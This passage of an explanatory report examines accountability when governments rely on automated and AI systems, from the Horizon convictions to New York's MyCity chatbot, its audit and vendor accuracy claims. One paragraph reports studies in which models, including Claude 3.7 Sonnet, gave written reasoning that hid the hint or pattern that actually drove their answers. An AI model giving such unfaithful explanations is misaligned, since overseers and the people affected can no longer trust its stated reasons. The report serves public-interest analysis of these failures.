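In England and Wales, criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, prosecutors had to prove that it was. The Post Office relied on Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, to accuse the people who ran its branches of stealing money that was missing only in the system's records. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon data. To rebut the presumption, the accused needed records of Horizon's faults, which the Post Office and Fujitsu held.

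In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024. An agency that relies on a system's output against someone should therefore have to show that the system was working, because that person usually has no means of showing a fault.

### Legal rights to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally bars decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. National law can permit them if it includes safeguards. Spain's data protection authority found in 2024 that BOSCO makes such decisions, even though a supplier communicates the result.

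Two rulings of the EU Court of Justice have strengthened these rights. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a lender had turned down an applicant because of a score from a German credit agency. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same may apply to a vendor whose scores officials nearly always follow. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a woman had been refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had actually been used. A formula alone would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

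Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, because it also covers decisions in which a human takes part. A person significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the agency what role a high-risk AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The high-risk list includes systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits. The article's original start date was 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone the rules for systems on that list to 2 December 2027, and it is doubtful that anyone can make much use of Article 86 before then.

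Britain loosened its rule on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since the change took effect in February 2026, agencies can make many more decisions without a human. They must tell the person affected about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which many disability claims contain.

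From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act, including federal agencies, must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that software makes or substantially helps to make. This will help journalists and lawyers find automated systems, but it does not entitle a person to reasons for a decision in their own case.

### Reasons written by a language model

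Civio would have learned much less from the source code of a language model. That code mostly contains general instructions for multiplying numbers, and it would look the same whether or not the tool wrongly refused widows. The model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, which nobody can read as rules. The agency's instructions to the model, the documents the model retrieves and the results of tests are far more informative.

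A model can also explain its own output, but experiments have shown that the explanation may not be faithful, meaning that the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the output. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and gave plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic planted hints in questions for models that write out their reasoning before answering. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Current models may do better, but an official still can't tell from a fluent explanation whether it is faithful.

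A tester can check a stated reason by changing the fact it depends on. Suppose a tool recommends refusing a housing claim in 19 of 20 runs, and the stated reason is a missing tenancy agreement. The tester adds the agreement and runs the case 20 more times. If the tool still recommends refusal in 18 of them, the missing agreement was not the main reason. The *Dun & Bradstreet* court suggested giving people a similar comparison.

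Officials also give reasons that are not their real ones. Appeal bodies deal with this by checking whether the evidence and the law support the stated reasons, and by questioning the official if necessary. They can treat a letter drafted by a model the same way if an official has checked its reasons and adopted them. But this will not uncover a hidden factor such as nationality if the stated reasons look sound. Finding such a factor requires comparing many cases, which is more urgent with a model because one model may handle every claim in the country.

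### Records that make a challenge possible

A tribunal that reruns a case a year later may get a different answer, either by chance or because the vendor has replaced the model. The agency therefore has to keep a record of what happened at the time.

| Record | What a claimant or tribunal can check |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, including standing instructions from the agency or vendor | Whether the instructions favoured one result or omitted a key fact |
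| The retrieved documents, as they read that day | Whether the rule was current and covered her case |
| The model version and settings | Whether a known fault affected her case |
| The unedited output | What the official saw |
| Human edits, with names and times | Whether anyone corrected the draft, and how long they had it |

Such records can contradict an official's account, as the word "batch" did in Kristen Mendyk's case in Michigan. They also let the agency find other victims. If one letter cited an out-of-date page, the agency can search for every other letter that drew on it. The agency should keep the records at least until the deadline for appeals has passed, and limit who can read them, because they contain private information. The vendor may hold some of them, so the contract has to give the agency access.

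### Why most errors survive

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 wrong decisions, 5 per cent of the people affected appeal, and 80 per cent of those appeals succeed. The 500 appeals correct 400 decisions, so 9,600 wrong decisions stand. In general, if *W* decisions are wrong, a share *a* of the people affected appeal, and a share *s* of those appeals succeed, then *W*(1 − *as*) wrong decisions remain.

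A better tribunal would barely help, because 9,500 errors would remain even if every appeal succeeded. At an 80 per cent success rate, 62.5 per cent of the people affected would have to appeal for half the errors to be corrected. The Idaho evidence suggests that the people who don't appeal are likely to include those least able to cope with the loss.

Managers can also mistake a low number of appeals for public satisfaction. If the 10,000 errors are among 200,000 decisions and nobody else appeals, 99.75 per cent of decisions go unchallenged. The share of appeals that succeed is a better warning sign, but it also leaves out everyone who gave up.

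Appeals are much more useful if the agency treats each successful one as a fault report. Suppose it traces the 400 successful appeals to five faults that together caused 7,000 of the errors. It can then correct all 7,000 without waiting for more appeals, leaving 3,000. Someone must have the duty to look for the causes and the money to correct the cases. Even then, people will have gone without what they were entitled to until the corrections are made, so the main safeguard has to come before the system is in use.

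### Cost and fraud

Writing good reasons for 100,000 decisions, at ten minutes each, would occupy about ten officials for a year. But people who get everything they asked for rarely need more than a line. If 15 per cent of the decisions are unfavourable, explaining only those in full takes about 2,500 hours, or a year's work for one and a half officials. Where ordinary code calculates the amount, it can print each step with almost no extra work. Clear rules can also save money later, and the Idaho judge expected written standards to make hearings quicker.

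An agency can reasonably keep secret how it chooses cases to inspect, because revealing this could help people commit fraud. If claimants knew that the agency never checks claims below €500, dishonest ones would stay below €500. The agency has a much weaker case for hiding the eligibility rules, which are already public law, or the evidence it relies on when it stops someone's payment. The Dutch parents who received blacked-out files could not answer the accusations against them, whether they were honest or not.

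A few details, such as the name of an informant who could face reprisals, may have to stay hidden even during an appeal. The agency can show these to the tribunal in private and give the claimant a summary detailed enough to respond to.

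## Accountability when a purchased system is wrong

A successful appeal corrects a decision, but it doesn't make anyone explain how the error happened or stop using the system that caused it. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship in which someone has a duty to explain their conduct, a forum can question them and judge the explanation, and they may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament or an auditor, and the consequence might be an order to pay compensation or the loss of a contract or a job.

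Transparency only supplies information for accountability. An agency can publish its software's code and error rates even if nobody has the power to judge them. Legal liability is a duty to pay or to accept a penalty, and a government can meet it without explaining much. Australia settled the Robodebt claims before any court had decided whether officials had committed misfeasance. Blame assigns fault to a person, often whoever was closest to the error. A caseworker who signs a bad draft may be blamed even though someone else required her to check 200 a day.

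### Who can point to whom

A purchased system usually involves at least six parties, and each controls something different.

| Party | What it controls | Whom it can point to |
|---|---|---|
| Minister or mayor | Policy, budget, whether the system continues | The agency head, who said it was ready |
| Agency head | The decision to buy and launch | The system owner, who ran the project |
| System owner, the official in charge of the project | Requirements, testing, monitoring | The integrator, which built it |
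| Frontline official | Individual cases | The system, or the manager who set the workload |
| Integrator, the company that adapts the model for the agency | Instructions, retrieval, the screen people see | The model developer, or the agency that supplied the documents |
| Model developer | Training and updates | The agency, which chose the use |

Because the developer can in turn blame the agency, each party can blame another. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. The excuses may all be honest. If a chatbot gives the wrong minimum wage, the agency's web page may be out of date, the search may have fetched the wrong page, or the model may have ignored the right one. A different party is responsible for each of these failures. Only someone with the logs can tell which one occurred, and the person who received the answer doesn't have them.

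### New York's chatbot for business owners

New York City launched an AI chatbot for business owners in October 2023 as part of its MyCity website. Mayor Eric Adams announced it, the Office of Technology and Innovation ran it, and Microsoft supplied the AI service. A company called Nuvalence worked on it with the city's Department of Small Business Services. The chatbot's answers went straight to the public, with no frontline official in between.

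The city invited people to rely on the chatbot. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* of the launch, business owners could ask it questions instead of searching "Web page after Web page". It drew on more than 2,000 city pages and would help them comply with the law.

In March 2024 the nonprofit newsroom The Markup and the local outlet THE CITY published tests of the chatbot. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It’s Encouraging Illegal Behavior* reports answers stating that employers could take a cut of workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, both of which are illegal. Quartz quotes another answer, that "landlords are not required to accept tenants on rental assistance", although the city has banned such discrimination since 2008, with some exceptions. Quartz got the opposite answer when it asked the same question.

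New York City kept the chatbot online, Offenhartz (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*. Its page had already carried a note that the content might be incorrect or harmful. Officials then called it "a beta product" and told people not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. But the chatbot answered yes when The Markup asked whether it could be used for professional business advice.

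Adams promised to fix the problems and have "the best chatbot system on the globe". His chief adviser compared the chatbot's errors to those of the MapQuest route planner in its early days. But a driver usually notices a wrong turn within minutes, while an employer misled by the chatbot may keep her staff's tips for years before anyone objects.

### The audit

The New York City Comptroller, the city's elected auditor, examined the MyCity chatbot in an *Audit Report* published on 30 December 2025. The auditors repeated questions word for word, reworded them, retried questions that the chatbot had answered wrongly according to press reports, and tested languages other than English.

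The chatbot gave no information when first asked whether a restaurant could leave its trash five feet from the property line, but gave a detailed answer when asked the same question again. A question about summer camps "for kid 5 year old" failed, but worked when the words were in a more usual order. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also changed the result. The auditors noted that this could particularly disadvantage people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language.

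The chatbot did not perform much better in the city's own records. In one review, it failed to answer 23 of the 48 questions it should have answered, including who the mayor was.

The two sides also disagreed about how to count:

- People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 70 of them rated the answer. Fifty of the ratings were negative, which the auditors reported as 71 per cent. The agency put negative feedback at about 2.25 per cent of all responses. Fifty out of 2,200 gives almost exactly that figure, so both sides were probably describing the same 50 clicks. The agency's figure treats everyone who gave no rating as satisfied, while the auditors' figure covers only people who bothered to click, and unhappy users may be more likely to do so. Neither measures whether the answers were right.
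- The agency claimed accuracy above 95 per cent. It had divided by the number of questions in its records and not by the number people asked. If people ask 100 questions, the agency records 92 and 88 of the answers are right, accuracy is 96 per cent by the agency's method and 88 per cent by the auditors'. For August 2025, the auditors' method gave 84.8 to 92.7 per cent. That may be slightly too low, since some of the unrecorded questions may have received good answers.

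The audit's examples are mostly refusals and inconsistent answers, which are usually less harmful than confident illegal advice. The auditors also cautioned that their test results could not be generalized to all of the chatbot's answers, so it is unknown how often it was still advising people to break the law in 2025.

Most of the audit concerned the rest of MyCity, on which the city had spent more than $100 million through over 120 agreements with about 50 vendors. The city had chosen nearly all of the project's contractors without competition, according to New York Focus' *How Eric Adams’s MyCity Portal Became a $100 Million Question Mark* (2025). One vendor received $2.5 million for planning work, but the agency could not show the auditors the roadmap, detailed project plans or cost estimates it had paid for. The chatbot was a small part of the total. *New York City's AI Chatbot Keeps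 Getting Facts Wrong* (Shibu, 2024) put its cost at $600,000 six months after launch.

The agency rejected all seven recommendations, including one to probe the chatbot systematically for flaws. It said it already did this and gave the auditors a one-page summary of a 2023 test. In its full response, which the New York City Comptroller published with the audit, the agency also argued that generative AI by its nature may give different answers to the same question. That is true, but it's a reason to give fixed, lawyer-approved answers to common legal questions.

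### How it ended

The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced the chatbot's closure in January 2026 while explaining a $12 billion budget gap. He called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of his transition team had read the newsrooms' coverage and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. By 4 February the city had taken it down and posted a notice that its "beta test has ended".

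This was 22 months after the first published tests. The agency had given an explanation that was not very convincing, and the auditor had assessed it but could not make the agency act on that assessment. The consequence came only after a change of mayor, and for budgetary reasons. If the chatbot had cost almost nothing, as some AI tools for government do, it might still be running. People still disagree about what the city should do next. In July, Mamdani faced calls both to expand the use of AI and to restrict it, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

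### Following official advice and paying for it

Suppose a café owner asked the chatbot in 2024 whether she could refuse cash, she put up a card-only sign because of its answer, and the city fined her $1,000.

Someone misled by a private company's chatbot might get their money back. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had booked flights after a grandmother's death. According to the airline's chatbot, passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information, in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and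 found that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

Moffatt won by showing negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and carelessly made, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. The café owner would have trouble proving a duty of care, because the tribunal based it on the commercial relationship between a company and its customer. The ruling also left disclaimers untested, because Air Canada never produced the contract terms it relied on. In a mailing-list post titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the law academic Hedley (2024) called the ruling "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis.

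Governments have much stronger protection. Charles Richmond, a former US Navy welder with impaired eyesight, received a disability pension and drove a school bus part-time. He asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing the pension. Staff described a rule that Congress had since changed and gave him an outdated official form. Relying on this advice, he worked overtime and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to order payment because the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only as a statute authorises. The justices also feared endless lawsuits and thought agencies facing such claims might cut back the free information they give the public.

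The legal doctrine of estoppel can stop a party from going back on a statement that someone else relied on. The Supreme Court has never applied it against the federal government, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Civil Resource Manual*. A New York case closer to the café owner's situation, *London v. Hammel*, applies a similar rule that a mistaken opinion about the law does not bind a public body, even if the opinion came from the body that enforces that law.

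But the café owner wants the city not to punish her for following the advice on its website, whereas Richmond was asking for public money. Canadian law has a defence for this called officially induced error. The accused must show that she made an error of law, that she had considered the legal consequences, that an appropriate official gave her reasonable but wrong advice, and that she relied on it. Mondaq's *Misled by official, company proves officially induced error, beats charges* describes a company that escaped conviction over its snowploughs because a transport ministry official had misstated the registration rule in an email.

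It is unclear whether a chatbot counts as an appropriate official, but it probably should if the agency has put it on its own website to answer that kind of question. The requirement that the advice was reasonable is harder to meet, and the Supreme Court of Canada (2017) assesses it objectively. A prominent warning not to treat the chatbot's answers as legal advice would count against a person who relied on them.

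Under US tax law, the Internal Revenue Service must cancel a penalty caused by its wrong written advice if the taxpayer requested the advice in writing and gave accurate facts. Taxpayers who rely on its automated tools have no such assurance. The law professors Blank and Osofsky write in *Automating Federal Agencies* that these taxpayers may end up owing both the tax and a penalty. Blank and Osofsky proposed binding agencies to their automated guidance at least enough to protect users from penalties. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, adopted 20 of the pair's recommendations but not that one, according to Graedon (2026).

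Their proposal seems right, and it avoids most of the Supreme Court's worries. The café owner would still have to start accepting cash, and Richmond would still not receive a pension that Congress had denied him. Agencies would give up only fines. If 50 people a year proved that they had relied on the chatbot and each avoided a $1,000 fine, the city would lose $50,000 a year. The city could catch most false claims by checking the conversation logs, and it could refuse relief to anyone who had hidden a relevant fact or kept rephrasing the question until they got the answer they wanted.

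Waiving the fine would not compensate the people harmed by the chatbot's advice. If an employer kept tips because of that advice, she must still pay her workers that money. A tenant whom a landlord turned away because of a housing voucher has lost the chance to rent that home, and may not know that a chatbot was involved.

### Disclaimers and pilots

A disclaimer can usefully direct people to the official rule and warn them that their own case may be unusual. The Administrative Conference's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) warns that people may rely too much on answers that seem personal. But telling someone that an answer may be wrong is different from making her bear the consequences of the error.

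The agency can usually prevent the error with far less work than users can. If 1,000 owners ask about the same 50 rules and each spends 15 minutes checking the answer, they spend 250 hours. A city lawyer who spends 15 minutes on each rule spends 12.5 hours. Many of the owners would also check badly, since they turned to the chatbot because they found the rules difficult. Graedon reports that people who can't afford professional advice are the most likely to use these tools.

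New York's disclaimer also contradicted the chatbot's purpose. The city had offered the chatbot as a replacement for searching official pages, then told users to check every answer against those pages. A disclaimer also cannot bind the tenant or the waiter, who never saw it.

A disclaimer has more force when the answer depends on facts that only the user knows. Someone who asks whether an expense is deductible without mentioning that half of it was personal should bear some of the risk. The minimum wage and the duty to accept cash are different, because the city could have stated both correctly for everyone.

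Calling a system a "pilot" or a "beta" shouldn't shift the loss to its users either. A real pilot has an end date, a limited group of users and a standard it must meet to continue. MyCity's chatbot was open to anyone for more than two years, and officials told the auditors they had no plans to move it out of beta. An agency that is still finding out whether a tool works has more reason to compensate users for losses the tool causes. It could promise that nobody will pay a penalty for following the tool's answers during the trial.

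### Why the agency has to answer

The case for holding the agency responsible, whatever its vendors did, has two main premises.

An agency can't transfer its legal power to a contractor through a purchase contract alone, although a legislature can transfer a power to a private body. New York State's rules on social services let an agency hire a contractor to accept applications, but the agency remains responsible for deciding who is eligible. MyCity's managers cited these rules when they refused to add automatic eligibility checks to the childcare application.

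The second premise is that the agency chose the tool. It bought a chatbot, had it answer legal questions, launched it and kept it running. The café owner chose none of this and has no contract with Microsoft or Nuvalence. The premise is weaker when a central office buys a product for every department, though a department that gives claimants the tool has still decided to use it for that purpose.

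The conclusion also depends on a principle of fairness, that whoever holds a power over people and chooses how to exercise it must answer to them for the results. If the party at fault were responsible instead, the affected person would have to find out which of six organisations caused the error, usually without access to the logs, before she could ask anyone for a correction. The agency can much more easily correct the case first and then recover what it can from its vendors under the contract. A vendor's refund, like Deloitte's to the Australian government over a report with AI-generated errors, goes to the agency that bought the work and does not by itself help the people the work has harmed.

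### Control without understanding

One objection is that it's unfair to hold an agency responsible for a model it can't understand and that the vendor may change without telling it. Blank and Osofsky found that federal agency lawyers were often unsure how even simpler guidance tools arrived at their answers. Graedon reports that only two or three employees typically build and maintain a tool that millions of people consult.

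An agency can control how a system is used without understanding its internal workings. It can test the answers, restrict the topics, replace risky answers with fixed text and switch the system off. New York City staff reviewed their chatbot's answers every week, corrected some of them and apparently narrowed the range of questions it would answer, and the city eventually closed it. The reporters who found the chatbot's unlawful advice also had no access to the model's internals. They found it by typing in questions whose answers they knew.

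A junior official who followed a sound testing plan and missed an unusual error in a purchased system has done nothing wrong. The agency still owes the affected person an explanation and a correction, even if no one was careless. If an agency can't find out how often a tool gives wrong legal advice, it should not use the tool for that purpose.

### Named officials and chief AI officers

Several governments have tried to solve the problem of many hands by naming one person to be accountable. Since 2024, major US federal agencies have had to appoint chief AI officers, and Australian federal agencies have had to name accountable officials for AI. White House instructions from April 2025 require US agencies to stop using high-impact AI that lacks certain minimum safeguards, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard in writing.

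There is very little public evidence that accountable officials have stopped a harmful system. This is weak evidence that they are ineffective, because a tool that an official rejects before the tender will probably never make the news. Agencies could publish how many systems these officials have refused, paused or closed, along with every waiver.

New York's experience gives some reason for doubt. The agency told auditors that each MyCity contract had a designated in-house project manager, and that at least 15 people worked in project management roles. When the auditors asked who the managers were and what they were responsible for, they received generic job descriptions, which did not include managing the project's long-term goals. None of these people took the chatbot down in the 22 months after the press showed it was giving illegal advice.

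A named official needs the authority to switch a system off without first persuading the people who launched it. She also needs a threshold for doing so that is set in advance, such as two wrong answers in a weekly test of 50 legal questions, so that she doesn't have to argue about whether a problem is serious while elected leaders are publicly supporting the system. Someone whose career depends on a successful launch is badly placed to do this job alone.

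Governments could adapt an older British arrangement. The most senior civil servant in each department answers personally to Parliament for its spending. If a minister wants to do something this official considers improper, unworkable or poor value, the official must ask for a written instruction, which the government normally publishes. The minister can still proceed, but can no longer claim that the department supported the decision.

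## What vendors disclose about their systems

Before a purchase, the official who will have to answer for a system gets most of her information about how well it works from the vendor. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees who handle technology purchases in seven US cities. Vendors often gave basic facts about their products only when asked, and sales demonstrations shaped much of what staff believed. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor that it might give wrong answers.

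### The parts of a testable claim

One vendor told governments that its product had "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but nobody outside the company could repeat that test. A testable claim must specify the task, the data, the metric, the result, a comparison and the conditions. The last column below shows the claim rewritten this way for an imaginary county chatbot.

| Part | What the vendor wrote | What a buyer could check |
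|---|---|---|
| Task | "response" | Answering residents' questions about food assistance, in English |
| Data | "internal testing" | 600 questions picked at random from those residents sent the county in March |
| Metric | "accuracy" | Share of answers that two benefits officers, working separately, both marked correct and complete |
| Result | "90%" | 540 right, 36 wrong, 24 refused |
| Comparison | None | The county's phone staff got 516 of the same questions right (86%) |
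| Conditions | None | Version 4.2, searching the county's web pages as they stood on 14 April, with nobody correcting the answers |

The breakdown of the result matters because 90 per cent accuracy on 600 questions could mean 60 refusals to answer or 60 confidently wrong appeal deadlines. A resident who gets a refusal has to make a phone call, but one who gets a wrong deadline can lose the benefit.

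A tool's reported accuracy depends on the mix of questions in the vendor's test. Suppose a tool answers 95 per cent of routine questions correctly and 70 per cent of unusual ones. If four-fifths of the test questions are routine, the vendor will report 90 per cent accuracy. An agency whose caseworkers use the tool only for unusual cases will get 70 per cent, even though the vendor reported its result honestly.

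### What 39 vendors wrote

US state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition in 2023, and more than 600 public bodies now belong. The coalition has tried to get better answers from vendors with a standard form, the AI FactSheet. The form has 23 open questions about a product's purpose, training data, performance and governance. Vendors generally have to complete one to join the coalition, which publishes completed forms in a searchable registry.

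Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied 39 forms that vendors submitted by October 2025. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two researchers scored the forms separately on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights nonprofit, and settled their differences by discussion. An answer with little or no relevant information scored 1, a general answer 2, and a specific one 3.

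Vendors did best at describing what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms scoring 3. On training data, 22 forms scored 1 and ten scored 2. One low-scoring vendor wrote only that its datasets were "collected with proprietary methods". A chatbot company scored 2 for saying it used its government customers' web pages. The maker of a writing assistant scored 3 for saying it trained on a random sample of text from free accounts, after removing identifying details. The score measures only how specific an answer is, and a city that read this one might well decide not to let staff use the free version.

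Answers about performance were worse. Twenty-one of the 39 forms contained no results, although 18 of those mentioned a metric. No form scored 3 on performance, a score that required both results and a description of the method. No vendor reported a test on a public dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products on the same questions.

Some vendors gave figures that measured something other than accuracy. One, for example, reported a 70 to 90 per cent reduction in the time it takes to write a report. A different vendor reported that its chatbot's precision was 79.5 per cent, against a target of 90. The researchers gave this disclosure a 2 because the vendor did not explain its test, but it is still useful for a buyer to know that the chatbot missed the vendor's own target.

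The scores cover only what vendors wrote on a public form, and some may have tested their products thoroughly and discussed the results in meetings. But these vendors chose to join a disclosure scheme, so the rest of the market may disclose less. The researchers volunteered in the coalition and developed the study with its leaders, which makes their unflattering findings more credible.

### Why the answers are thin

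Because the registry works as a marketplace, vendors treat the form partly as an advertisement, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Vendors also worried that competitors could use public records requests to obtain anything they told a government. One described its methods as "our edge". Small firms often have no lawyer to advise them on what to withhold. Many vendors build on another company's model and cannot describe its training data because they have never seen it.

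These are good reasons for leaving out training data and prompts, but they don't explain the missing test results nearly as well. A vendor can report how many of 600 questions its chatbot answered correctly without revealing its prompts, and it can test a product built on another company's model as easily as one built on its own. It seems more likely that some vendors have not run a proper test, and that others fear an honest score of 79.5 per cent will look bad beside a rival's claim of "high accuracy".

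Economic theory suggests that vendors should not benefit from withholding information about their systems. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that if sellers can easily prove their quality and buyers assume the worst of any seller who stays silent, the best sellers will disclose first, then the next best, and so on until only the worst have a reason to stay silent. Government buyers rarely assume the worst of silent vendors. One public official who spoke to Kuehnert and colleagues did not want to get technical about how the AI works. The coalition's review mostly checks whether a form is complete.

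Buyers who do ask for figures may not know how to interpret them. A privacy specialist in Johnson and colleagues' study said her department asked vendors for technical performance measures but could not tell whether the numbers were good. She wanted someone to set acceptable error rates, which existing guidance leaves to each city. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, found similar problems in British local government. Councils struggled to see past suppliers' hype, and the market power of a few large suppliers made it harder for them to get important information, its associate director writes in Global Government Forum's *Buying AI* (2024).

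Staff also need the power to refuse a purchase. When an IT director in one US city asked a vendor about a model's performance, the vendor said the information was "proprietary". Under city policy, that answer was unacceptable, so she did not buy the product. In other cities, the people who reviewed AI had no say in the final decision, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

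Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form is still useful for starting a conversation. If a vendor writes that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", the agency can ask who the reviewers are and how often they reject an output. One vendor gave a fuller, though imperfect, answer because it trusted the agency not to use the form as a trap. Johnson and colleagues describe a drone company that told a city where its technology performed poorly, which let the city write rules to keep the drones out of those places.

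This is a sensible use of the form if someone follows up. A form with little detail that is added to the procurement file without follow-up may be worse than no form, because it looks like evidence that somebody checked. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to base a quality certificate on the forms alone, and governments to combine them with tests, pilots and independent audits.

### An error rate of one in 100,000

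A precise figure can be as hard to check as a vague one. Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, sold hospitals a generative tool that summarises patients' conditions and treatment, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. At least four major hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's 2024 announcement of a settlement with Pieces. The state's investigation found that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate".

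Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces denied this and said the industry had no standard way to classify such errors. No court decided who was right. The company said it picked summaries at random, had a second AI system flag any that might contain a severe hallucination, and had a physician review the flagged summaries.

On that description, an error that the second system missed would never reach the physician or be counted in the statistics. If that system caught only half of the severe errors, the true rate would be twice the measured one. A buyer would also need to know what counted as "severe", and whether the 100,000 referred to summaries or to single statements in them. A hallucination rate leaves out omissions, such as an allergy missing from the summary. Even with perfect detection, Pieces would have had to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe error to be reasonably confident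 in its figure.

The settlement imposed no fine. If Pieces advertises such a figure, it must explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Pieces must also tell customers the types of data or models it used in training, the product's known limits, and the misuses that make errors more likely. Rangel (2024) writes in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* that these duties run until 2029 under state monitoring, although Pieces could ask to end them after a year. The law firm Kelley Drye points out in *The Eyes of Texas Are on AI* that buyers can use these terms as questions for any vendor of generative AI.

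In 2025 Smarter Technologies bought Pieces and built its note-taking technology into a new product, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution*.

### Enforcement since the settlement

Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that independent testing found it only 53 per cent accurate on general-purpose text, and that the company had trained or tuned the model to classify only academic writing. According to the FTC's announcement, the final order requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any such claim when it makes it, and to keep that evidence. What counts as reliable evidence for an AI product was still unsettled in 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims*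 (2025).

The FTC has narrowed its approach to AI but still pursues false claims about what products can do, according to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026). In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, a writing tool that customers could have used to produce fake reviews. In July 2026 it proposed a policy under which a wrong output is not deceptive in itself, but a company may break the law by misrepresenting how likely wrong outputs are.

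State attorneys general are also using existing consumer protection laws against AI companies (PYMNTS, *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws*, 2026). Arizona has sued OpenAI for allegedly deceiving residents about ChatGPT's safety (Arizona Attorney General, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*). The suit extends this kind of case from accuracy figures to a model developer's safety claims.

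These cases give vendors a reason not to invent numbers, but they come after customers have already bought the product. They may also encourage vagueness, since regulators can disprove "98 per cent" much more easily than "high accuracy". Buyers themselves therefore have to insist on figures.

### System cards and security certificates

When a vendor has no test results for the agency's task, it may offer documents about something else.

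| Document | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| System card, a model developer's report on a new model | Results of capability and safety tests, and known weaknesses | How the vendor's product performs with its own instructions and the agency's documents |
| SOC 2 report, by an accounting firm | Whether the vendor's controls protect data; one version also tests whether they worked over several months | Whether the answers are right |
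| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | That the company manages information security systematically | Whether the answers are right |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | That the company has a process for managing AI risks | Whether that process made this product accurate enough |

System cards often contain detailed and unflattering results. OpenAI's card for its o3 model, published in April 2025, reported that o3 hallucinated on 33 per cent of a set of questions about people, compared with 16 per cent for the older o1. A buyer could learn from this that a newer model may be worse in some respects. But the buyer can't predict from these figures how often a product built on o3 would misstate a benefits rule, since the vendor might have the product search official pages first. A vendor that depends on another company's model can at least name the exact version and pass on that model's card.

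Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies often rely on SOC 2 and ISO certificates because nothing comparable exists for bias or for whether a model suits a particular task. The certificates are worth having, since an AI assistant for caseworkers handles very private files. But a company with these certificates could still sell a chatbot that gives every claimant the wrong appeal deadline. The vendor also normally pays the assessor.

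### Ways to get better answers

An agency can reject any bid that leaves the performance questions blank. This puts the Grossman and Milgrom argument into practice, because a vendor that doesn't answer loses the sale. The questions have to be narrow, however, and someone has to check the answers. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits, but largely leaves them to judge whether their tools are covered. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study, they found audits from only 18. Tender requirements also don't cover tools that staff get for free or buy with a purchasing card, which is how most AI enters city government, according to Johnson and colleagues.

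A vendor that fears disclosure would help its competitors could put its prompts and training methods in a confidential annex and leave its test results in the public part of the disclosure. Agencies should be reluctant to keep error rates secret, because a claimant may need them to challenge a decision. Agencies also can't promise more secrecy than their public records laws allow.

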